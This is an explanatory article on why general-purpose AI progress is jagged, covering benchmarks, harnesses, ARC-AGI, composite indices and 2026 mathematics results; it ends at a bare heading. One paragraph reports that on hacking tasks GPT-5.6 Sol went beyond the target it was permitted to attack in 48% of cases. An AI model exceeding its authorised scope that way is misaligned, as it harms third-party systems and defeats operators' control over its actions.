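# Evaluating progress in general-purpose AI when advances are partial, narrow and uneven

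## What is uneven progress in general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can attempt many kinds of task, unlike software that does one job, such as a chess engine or a spam filter. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A single system can draft a contract, debug a program, summarise a medical paper and attempt a mathematical proof, but it will not do all of these equally well or improve at them equally fast from one version to the next. Any judgment of how far AI has come therefore depends largely on which tasks one looks at and how one counts half-finished work.

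### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

The core of such a system is a model, a large neural network trained on huge quantities of text and images and then on more specific tasks. On its own, a model only turns input into output, mostly text. It needs surrounding software, which engineers call a harness, to search the web, run code or fill in a form. The harness passes the model's output to tools, returns the results to the model, and may store notes during long jobs. A model that works through many steps in this way, without a person directing each one, is called an agent.

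A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A model's score can change a good deal with the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules. The company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 97.7% with Anthropic's own.

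Some public disagreement about AI similarly arises because people are describing different systems. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, has pointed out that many people based their opinion of AI on the free version of ChatGPT and its silly mistakes, while others use the newest models inside capable harnesses (The Decoder, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*).

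Most benchmarks measure capability, meaning what a system can do, rather than propensity, meaning what it tends to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports both for hacking. On ExploitGym, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, against 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the two models hacking tasks that were very hard or impossible, and counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, so on this test, at least, the more capable attacker was also better behaved.

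Some scores mix capability and propensity. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending business for a year. Mowshowitz relays the company's finding that Fable 5.2 did badly. It paid 40% more for its stock and struggled with memory. It also treated supplier collapses and customer complaints as traps, and kept its orders small. Nobody can tell from the final bank balance how much of the poor result comes from weak business skills and how much from wariness.

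### Where the word "jagged" comes from

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and assume they are easy, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

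It still described robots fairly well in early 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reported that robots had a success rate of 12% on household tasks, against 89.4% on a benchmark of simulated manipulation. General-purpose models have since moved into robotics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported substantial progress on robotics tests, including one with a simulated two-armed robot, on which Fable 5.2 beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. But that test is also a simulation, and the AI Index figures show that robots can perform much worse on real household tasks than in simulations.

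The image of a jagged edge comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants worked on inventing and marketing a new product, through 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well. Those with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Other consultants received a business case designed to lie just beyond GPT-4's abilities, where the right recommendation depended on combining spreadsheet figures with details in interview notes. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer on this case than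 those without it.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study's numbers no longer describe current models. The study's design still matters because the two kinds of work looked about equally hard to the people doing them. They could not tell which work was beyond the model's abilities, and on that work they did worse with the model than without it.

On 25 July 2024 Karpathy applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves rather than to the frontier. He posted about "jagged intelligence", the odd fact that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems yet fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 consultant study, replied within three minutes with a link to it. Karpathy then conceded that the phrase might have come from there.

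Karpathy was struck by the contrast between AI systems and people. In his 2024 posts, quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that many kinds of human knowledge and problem solving are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Everyone is better at some things than at others, but a teenager who wins a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly read a clock. Similar inferences about AI systems have often been wrong. Jaggedness, then, is unevenness in a system's abilities relative to the pattern found in people, and researchers have since proposed several ways to measure it numerically.

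### Which contrasts still hold

Examples of jaggedness, such as clock reading, go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI compared the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 Olympiad, 35 out of 42 points, with results from ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks. The best model on ClockBench was right 50.1% of the time, and people were right 90.1% of the time. An older leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page has the best model at 39.4%.

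By November 2026, models had improved enough at reading clocks that *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 as automatic clock readers, chosen for their ClockBench results. It still checked their readings against a specialised network and human annotators, because models of this type remain unreliable on precise geometry. Earlier in the year, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* had similarly judged that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 solved many image problems that had stumped the best models of 2025, but reasoned about geometry roughly as young children do. The clock example is therefore best treated as history, although the wider weakness in geometry had shrunk rather than disappeared.

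A puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread online in February 2026. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. R&D World reported that when the company Opper tested 53 models, the answer from 42 was to walk.

Progress in scientific replication is harder to judge because the scores in the AI Index come from an earlier generation of models. The AI Index reported that the best systems scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which asks them to reproduce astrophysics papers, and 38.8% on PaperArena, another test of research work, where experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. On Terminal-Bench Science, which covers scientific work at a computer's command line, OpenAI reported 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 later reached 74.6%. With related skills improving this quickly, it would be rash to treat the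 replication figures as current.

Another contrast, between mathematics and office work, persisted into the last months of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. The highest AutomationBench score Mowshowitz reports for any model is 53.9%. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Astra scored 8.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 7.2%.

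Within science, Astra answered 96% of the graduate-level exam questions in GPQA Diamond correctly but scored 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a test of data analysis in genetics. Each percentage depends on how hard the tasks are and how strict the marking is, so the scores do not mean that Astra is ten times better at mathematics than at law. However, they show that near-perfect results in one field do not predict results in another.

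A less obvious gap is between producing work and judging it. Mollick gave Fable 5.2 open-ended assignments and described the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Asked for original research on entrepreneurship, the model chose a question, found public data on company registration fees in Colorado and the United Kingdom, and wrote a paper that Mollick, a professor in that field, rated above what second-year doctoral students usually produce. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The first version of a website about a famously difficult literature course was accurate but joyless. The model fixed such faults within minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but did not notice them on its own.

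This is one expert's experience with a handful of tasks, and Mollick is unsure how much of the trouble came from the instructions. Even so, the jaggedness Mollick describes has shifted from simple errors that anyone can spot to weaknesses in taste and judgement that take expertise to notice.

### The pace of change

Humanity's Last Exam gives a sense of how fast AI is progressing. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models were already scoring close to the maximum on older academic tests. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, and the best questions shared a $500,000 prize pool. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a preview version with 2,700 questions across dozens of subjects, each with a definite answer that a computer can mark.

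"Humanity's Last Exam" (Phan et al., early 2025) reported that the best model scored 8% on the benchmark's full set of questions. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the early models had to answer without tools such as web search, but the rise would still be large after any plausible correction.

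Scale AI itself wrote that a high score on the exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not alone suggest an ability to do research. The exam results are also another example of unevenness. GPT-6 Astra had near-perfect results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, but scored 57.2% on the exam with tools, below the 65% scored by Anthropic's older Fable 5.1.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When it came out in the spring of 2026, leading systems could master none of its puzzles. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, and later in the year OpenAI, using its own harness, reported 99.9% for Astra.

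### Why progress is uneven

Much of this unevenness comes from how developers train models. Models first learn from existing data, chiefly text from the internet. The Indian Express points out, in discussing the limits of today's systems, that this data contains a great deal about what people write and program but comparatively little about what happens in the physical world.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring approaches more likely. This works best when a computer can do the scoring. A program can check a numerical answer or test a piece of code millions of times at little cost, but no program can reliably tell whether a legal memo is wise or a website about poetry is dull. For such work, developers rely on human graders or other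 models, which are slower or less trustworthy. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of unofficial notes on Karpathy's views, models are most capable where rewards are verifiable and stagnate elsewhere.

Automatic checking cannot fully explain why progress is uneven. Reading a clock has one right answer that is easy to check, yet models were bad at it for years. Someone also has to assemble the examples and decide that the skill is worth the computing time. A lot of this effort has gone into programming.

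According to an anecdote in the notes on Karpathy, the jump in chess strength from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 owed much to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data, although observers attributed it to size alone. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates how a decision inside one company can look like a general advance to outsiders.

The July result on ARC-AGI-3 may be a more recent instance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the puzzle format became public. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, credited the model with stronger logical reasoning. On Witness, a private collection of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Training on similar puzzles could explain this pattern, but that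 is unproven because Anthropic has not explained the gain.

The design of the models may also limit what they can do. ClockBench suggests that reading a clock may require reasoning within the image itself, whereas models usually reason in text. Understanding AI suggests that superhuman ability in geometry may require changes to model architecture. Developers publish so little about their training data that outsiders can seldom tell whether a weakness comes from a model's design or from too little training on the task.

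### Partial, narrow and uneven progress

People often run together three situations that call for different evidence.

Progress is partial when a system can do some of a task but not all of it, and any figure for it depends on what counts as done. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.2 scores 89% with credit for completed steps and 55% when only finished tasks count. In a looser example, Mollick tried to have the model start a company. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plausible plan with prices and marketing. Whether it could have run the business is unknown because Mollick stopped at a demonstration.

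Progress is narrow when it happens in only one domain. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and by June Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Taken alone, this large gain is evidence only about progress in mathematics.

Progress is uneven when abilities change at different speeds. These changes can differ widely within a single release, as shown by the scores Mowshowitz collected for Fable 5.2 when compared with those of the best earlier Claude model.

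| Benchmark | Best earlier Claude model | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD 2.1 (computer-aided design, without tools) | 49% | 75% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 58.7% | 74.6% |
| AutomationBench | 42.5% | 51.4% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (finished jobs only) | 53% | 55% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| HealthBench (adjusted for length) | 62% | 60% |

Not every row reflects a change in ability. Mowshowitz attributes the AutomationBench gain essentially to spending more on each task, and the two-point dip on a health test may be noise. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for either explanation. After a week with the new model, someone who designs machine parts and someone who drafts contracts could give opposite but equally accurate accounts of how much AI had improved.

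## Does a narrow advance count as progress towards general intelligence?

The designer of machine parts might then call the new model a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with abilities as broad as people's. Philosophers and computer scientists have objected to this kind of inference since the 1960s. Their objections rest on different assumptions, and events in 2026 weakened some objections more than others.

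### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it in his criticism of AI. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists it first among four fallacies she blames for overconfident predictions.

The fallacy is to treat a machine's impressive result in one area as movement along a line from today's programs to general intelligence. Dreyfus complained that on this view any improvement counts as progress, however trivial. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards a moon landing. The monkey gets a few metres closer to the moon but can't reach it by climbing. Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle that researchers kept failing to expect.

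The objection shows that one success is poor evidence that a method will keep working, but not that any particular success leads nowhere. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-show program Watson, and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. Deep Blue and Watson fit the fallacy well. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that neither could move to a new kind of problem without substantial reprogramming, which they compare to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

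GPT-3 has led to more progress than the other two systems. Its successors, which OpenAI built by broadly the same method, write software, interpret images and prove theorems. All three systems were impressive in their day, so that did not indicate which would lead to the most progress. The amount of rebuilding each one needed before its next task was a better guide.

### If abilities work only in combination

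There may be real progress towards AGI that tests cannot detect. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, start from what they call cognitive synergy, the idea that human-level intelligence depends on many components helping one another. Suppose it needs ten components. A system with all ten is as capable as a person, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. A team that went from two components to six would have done much of the work, but its system could still hardly do anything.

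They also assume that the synergy is "tricky", meaning that for any single task, some much simpler program will beat the six-component system, because a part that must cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. A narrow program would then score better on any test, even though the unfinished general system is closer to the goal. They conclude that AGI developers should not worry much about producing impressive intermediate results.

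That conclusion was convenient for them, since they were building such a system, OpenCog. People with a hopeless project could make the same argument just as easily. But the OpenCog developers acknowledged that they had proved nothing, and wrote that they would celebrate if someone found a good measure of partial progress.

### A roadmap with milestones

Ben Goertzel also co-wrote the 2012 paper by Adams and colleagues, which tried to set the kind of milestones that tricky cognitive synergy, if it exists, would make nearly impossible. The paper grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. The group adopted its goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of human jobs.

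One proposed set of milestones between a newborn's abilities and general intelligence includes learning unfamiliar video games, attending a virtual preschool and working through a school reading curriculum. It also includes the Wozniak test, in which a robot enters a stranger's house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee. The milestones have no fixed order because some research programmes begin with perception and movement and others with language and logic, so any sequence would have favoured one approach.

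The paper also lists fourteen areas of competence, including memory, planning and social interaction, and offers a rule of thumb. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, its makers could claim interesting progress. At 50%, across several scenarios, they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they would be close to general intelligence.

Adams and colleagues saw that a developer could pass a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs plus a routine that picks the right one. To guard against this, they favoured broad families of tasks, set in places the developers had not seen in advance, and included many tasks that require learning. They conceded that this approach does not give a precise measure.

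The percentages are the weakest part. They give every area equal weight, so a system could reach 90% while lacking the one ability the others depend on, the case that worried Goertzel and Wigmore. Google DeepMind's later Levels of AGI scheme rates depth and breadth separately. The scenarios have held up better because they describe things anyone can check. AI systems can now learn at least some kinds of unfamiliar game without instructions. The coffee test looks much further off, because robots still often failed at real household tasks early in 2026.

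### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In the comments under Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, the researcher Richard Loosemore proposed judging a system by how it had learned its skills rather than by what it could do. Goertzel replied that a programmer could fake the learning by having the system reveal finished skills one by one. François Chollet, an AI researcher, later developed a similar idea into a full theory.

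Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill from intelligence. Skill at a task is something a developer can buy, with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, so a high score may reveal little about the system's capacity to cope with anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, the measure is an average over a chosen range of tasks of this ratio:

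generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Experience is the data and practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is high when the task requires much that the practice did not cover. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, but one takes a hundred games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent.

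To test this, Chollet devised the puzzles now called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the system gets a few pairs of coloured grids, must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies that rule to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers help little. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with games without instructions.

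ARC-AGI-3's scoring follows the theory, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The score on each level is the square of a ratio, the number of actions a competent first-time human player took divided by the number the AI took, and is capped at 100%. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1%. Computation between moves doesn't affect the score.

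Leading models' scores rose from almost zero to nearly full marks within six months. The table shows selected results from ARC Prize's *Results* page as of late November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
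| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

None of the three versions of ARC-AGI now separates the best models by much, but the newest, ARC-AGI-3, still separates the models below them. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small tie on the oldest version and are 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap could come from the harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra falls from 100% to 70.3% on the standard harness, where the model can carry only its own notes from one move to the next.

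According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the benchmark's measure, Astra learned new games more efficiently than people do. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

It is less clear whether it did so by Chollet's full definition. Counting actions measures only the experience a system gains inside the game. The definition also divides by prior knowledge, and a model trained on much of the internet brings a vast amount of it to a puzzle. Counting actions also leaves out computing cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the earlier versions, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

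*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for just one class of puzzle.

Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that narrow programs could game almost any test of partial progress, and one small model gives that suspicion some support. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network that solved about 76% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a test Chollet designed to resist such programs. The company trained the network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, and it can do nothing else. It has 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and training and testing took a little over four hours on a single chip.

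But the same small network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and general-purpose models lead on both versions. The winner of the 2026 ARC Prize competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, still behind GPT-6.2, though the comparison is not quite fair because competitors had to work offline. The tricky cognitive synergy hypothesis predicts instead that specialised programs will beat incomplete general ones at any given task. Today's general-purpose models are plainly incomplete, yet they are useful to a great many people. A defender of the hypothesis could say that these models are not partial versions of a general intelligence at all, but then the hypothesis would not apply to them.

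### Moving goalposts and rising scores

People who think that narrow advances count often accuse sceptics of the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. This happened to chess after Deep Blue. ARC-AGI can look like another example, since a harder version has followed each time models caught up. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

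It is not quite fair to accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, no leading model could reach 1%, and it wrote then that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It has since called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, while noting that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Sceptics are not moving the goalposts if they state their standard in advance and concede the point when a machine meets it. The accusation is fairer against those who never say what would change their minds.

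Another common reply is that scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a gain in one area is at least weak evidence of gains elsewhere. In the 2011 discussion, Goertzel denied that this pattern carries over from people to machines. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved analogies at the time had none of those other abilities.

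General-purpose models are different, because the same network is used for all the tests, and the models rank in almost the same order in every column of the table. Even so, skill at one kind of task can be a poor guide to skill at another for months at a time. In July 2026, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the newest models could easily refute a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, yet GPT-5.6 scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, which tests skill at unfamiliar games. Inferring the second skill from the first would have been a mistake that month, but not by September, when Astra did superbly at both.

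### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics is the best test of these arguments, because in the autumn of 2026 AI systems moved from difficult exam questions to some of the most famous open problems. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow always stay smooth. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that speeds in the equations can become infinite, or "blow up", when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove that blowup can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao explained in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026).

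In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a computer-checkable version of it in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures in analysis.

In November, OpenAI's AI systems found a long-sought algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under a set of simple numerical limits. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. In "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI's systems also solved the other one. According to Faisal, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis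 working with Claude.

These results came at least partly from general-purpose systems. Claude, for example, also writes software and drafts business plans. There is less evidence that OpenAI's model is general-purpose, because the model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI posted in October is unreleased, and outsiders cannot test it on other tasks, such as reading a contract or a clock face. But Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which suggests little tailoring to individual problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, according to Retraction Watch's "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (October 2026), so it made no progress on roughly nine in ten.

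The first-step fallacy is a weaker objection to current AI than to Deep Blue, which needed reprogramming before it could do anything but play chess. OpenAI's model worked across thousands of different problems. It is harder to settle how much of the thinking the machines did themselves. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

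The gains have also reached neighbouring fields. In theoretical physics, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations right in "TheoPhysEval" (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026). In cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports calls from the government and large technology companies for a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

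Physics calculations and cryptography resemble mathematics in that someone can state the problem exactly and check the answer. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team similarly said that AI could work exhaustively through open problems once they had been formalised. The gains are much smaller where problems can't be stated and checked this way. Astra did well at physics but failed most of the Legal Agent Benchmark. A continuum of the kind Dreyfus doubted does seem to exist, at least across formal subjects, but the evidence from mathematics cannot show that it extends to law or housework.

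### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, thinks the rapid progress in mathematics will extend to other fields. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel's view changed. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

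The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research and so improves itself ever faster. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

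The dates 2030 and 2040 are for different events, so the disagreement is smaller than the ten-year gap suggests. Machines could surpass every expert at expert work and still need years to take over all the physical and organisational work that people do. But for Patel's date to be right, AI's success in mathematics must spread well beyond problems with checkable answers.

AI research is a sensible place to look for early signs because it includes both work that is easy to measure and work that isn't, such as choosing which experiment is worth running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated one such sign from OpenAI's data on how well its base models predict unseen text. In "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026), METR found that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This favours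 Patel's view if AI did much of the research behind the acceleration, but the error figures alone cannot establish that. Fable 5.2 showed little improvement on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which favours Erdil's view because a forecast about every field by 2030 has to include law.

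## Can many uneven test scores be combined into one number?

Patel and Erdil disagree about the pace of AI as a whole. Measuring that pace requires a composite index, a single number calculated from a system's scores on many benchmarks. The simplest kind is a plain average, which depends heavily on which benchmarks are included.

### Averages and weights

Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding test and 10 on a memory test, while model B scores 60 and 50. B has the higher average, 55 to 50. If a second coding test is added, so similar to the first that both models get the same scores on it, A's average rises to 63 and B's to 57, which puts A ahead even though neither model has changed.

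Counting the two coding tests as one would fix this, but someone would have to decide that they measure the same skill and how much that skill matters relative to memory. If coding has weight w and memory has the rest, A scores 10 + 80w and B scores 50 + 10w, so A leads whenever coding counts for more than four-sevenths of the total. Test results can't be used to decide whether coding should count for that much. A software company might set its weight at 90%, and a novelist who wants help keeping track of a long plot might set it at 20%. The company would then rightly choose A for its work, and the novelist would rightly choose B.

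A geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, falls sharply when any score is very low. On the original two tests, B gets about 55 and A only 30, and B still leads by 56 to 43 when the second coding test is added. Choosing this mean is also a judgement that a great strength cannot make up for a serious weakness. The same judgement comes up again with AGI scores made from ability profiles.

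Averaging also treats a percentage point as worth the same on every test, which is wrong when one test is multiple choice and another requires writing working software. And models are seldom run on the same tests, because developers stop running old benchmarks once every new model gets nearly full marks, and nobody runs new benchmarks on every old model. If each model's average covered only the tests it was run on, the models with the easiest tests would look best.

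### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to deal with differences in difficulty and with missing scores. It borrows from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A formula connects them:

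expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level well but is nearly useless for the rest, while WeirdML separates a wider range of models less sharply.

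The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. It covers 41 benchmarks, linked by models that took several of them, according to Epoch AI. For example, an old test and a new one might both have a slope of 0.1. An early model scores 50% on the old test and a later model scores 73%, which the formula converts into a 10-point lead over the early model. The later model scores 27% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty must be 10 points above the later model's capability. If a third model then scores 50% on the new test, it must be 20 points ahead of the early model, even though those two models have no test in common. The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks at once.

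The fit gives a range of plausible values for each model, and results from noisy benchmarks count for less. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its ability. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Gemini 3 Pro has 153 points, with a 90% range of 151 to 155. GPT-5.2 Pro, released a month later, has 155, with a range of 153 to 157. Small leads like this are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

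The index would still count a second, nearly identical coding test twice, because it treats each benchmark as separate evidence about the same underlying capability. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. This helps, but people make that choice before the statistical analysis begins.

### One main factor and a remainder

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single capability number would not make sense otherwise. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of several dozen language models on standard benchmarks. This method finds the weighted mix of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the mix that captures most of what is left, and so on. The first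 mix captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people's test results more than a century ago and named it the general factor.

Some of that 80% comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. If a school gave arithmetic and spelling tests to all its pupils, from age five to eighteen, the two sets of marks would rise together because older children do better at both, even if arithmetic lessons did nothing for spelling. AI models differ in size and release date much as pupils differ in age. People usually want to compare the best models of a single month, and among those the main factor accounts for less of the variation in scores and other differences account for more.

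After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) that the largest remaining pattern set Claude models apart from the others, as relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at images and mathematics. The pattern later changed, with Claude models improving sharply on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in the first half of 2026.

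A newer example is GPT-6 Astra, which, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, topped the index in September 2026 with a score of 166 and led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. A programmer who chose a model by its overall score would therefore have missed the leader in software engineering. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score while being very capable in its own field.

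### Order and distance

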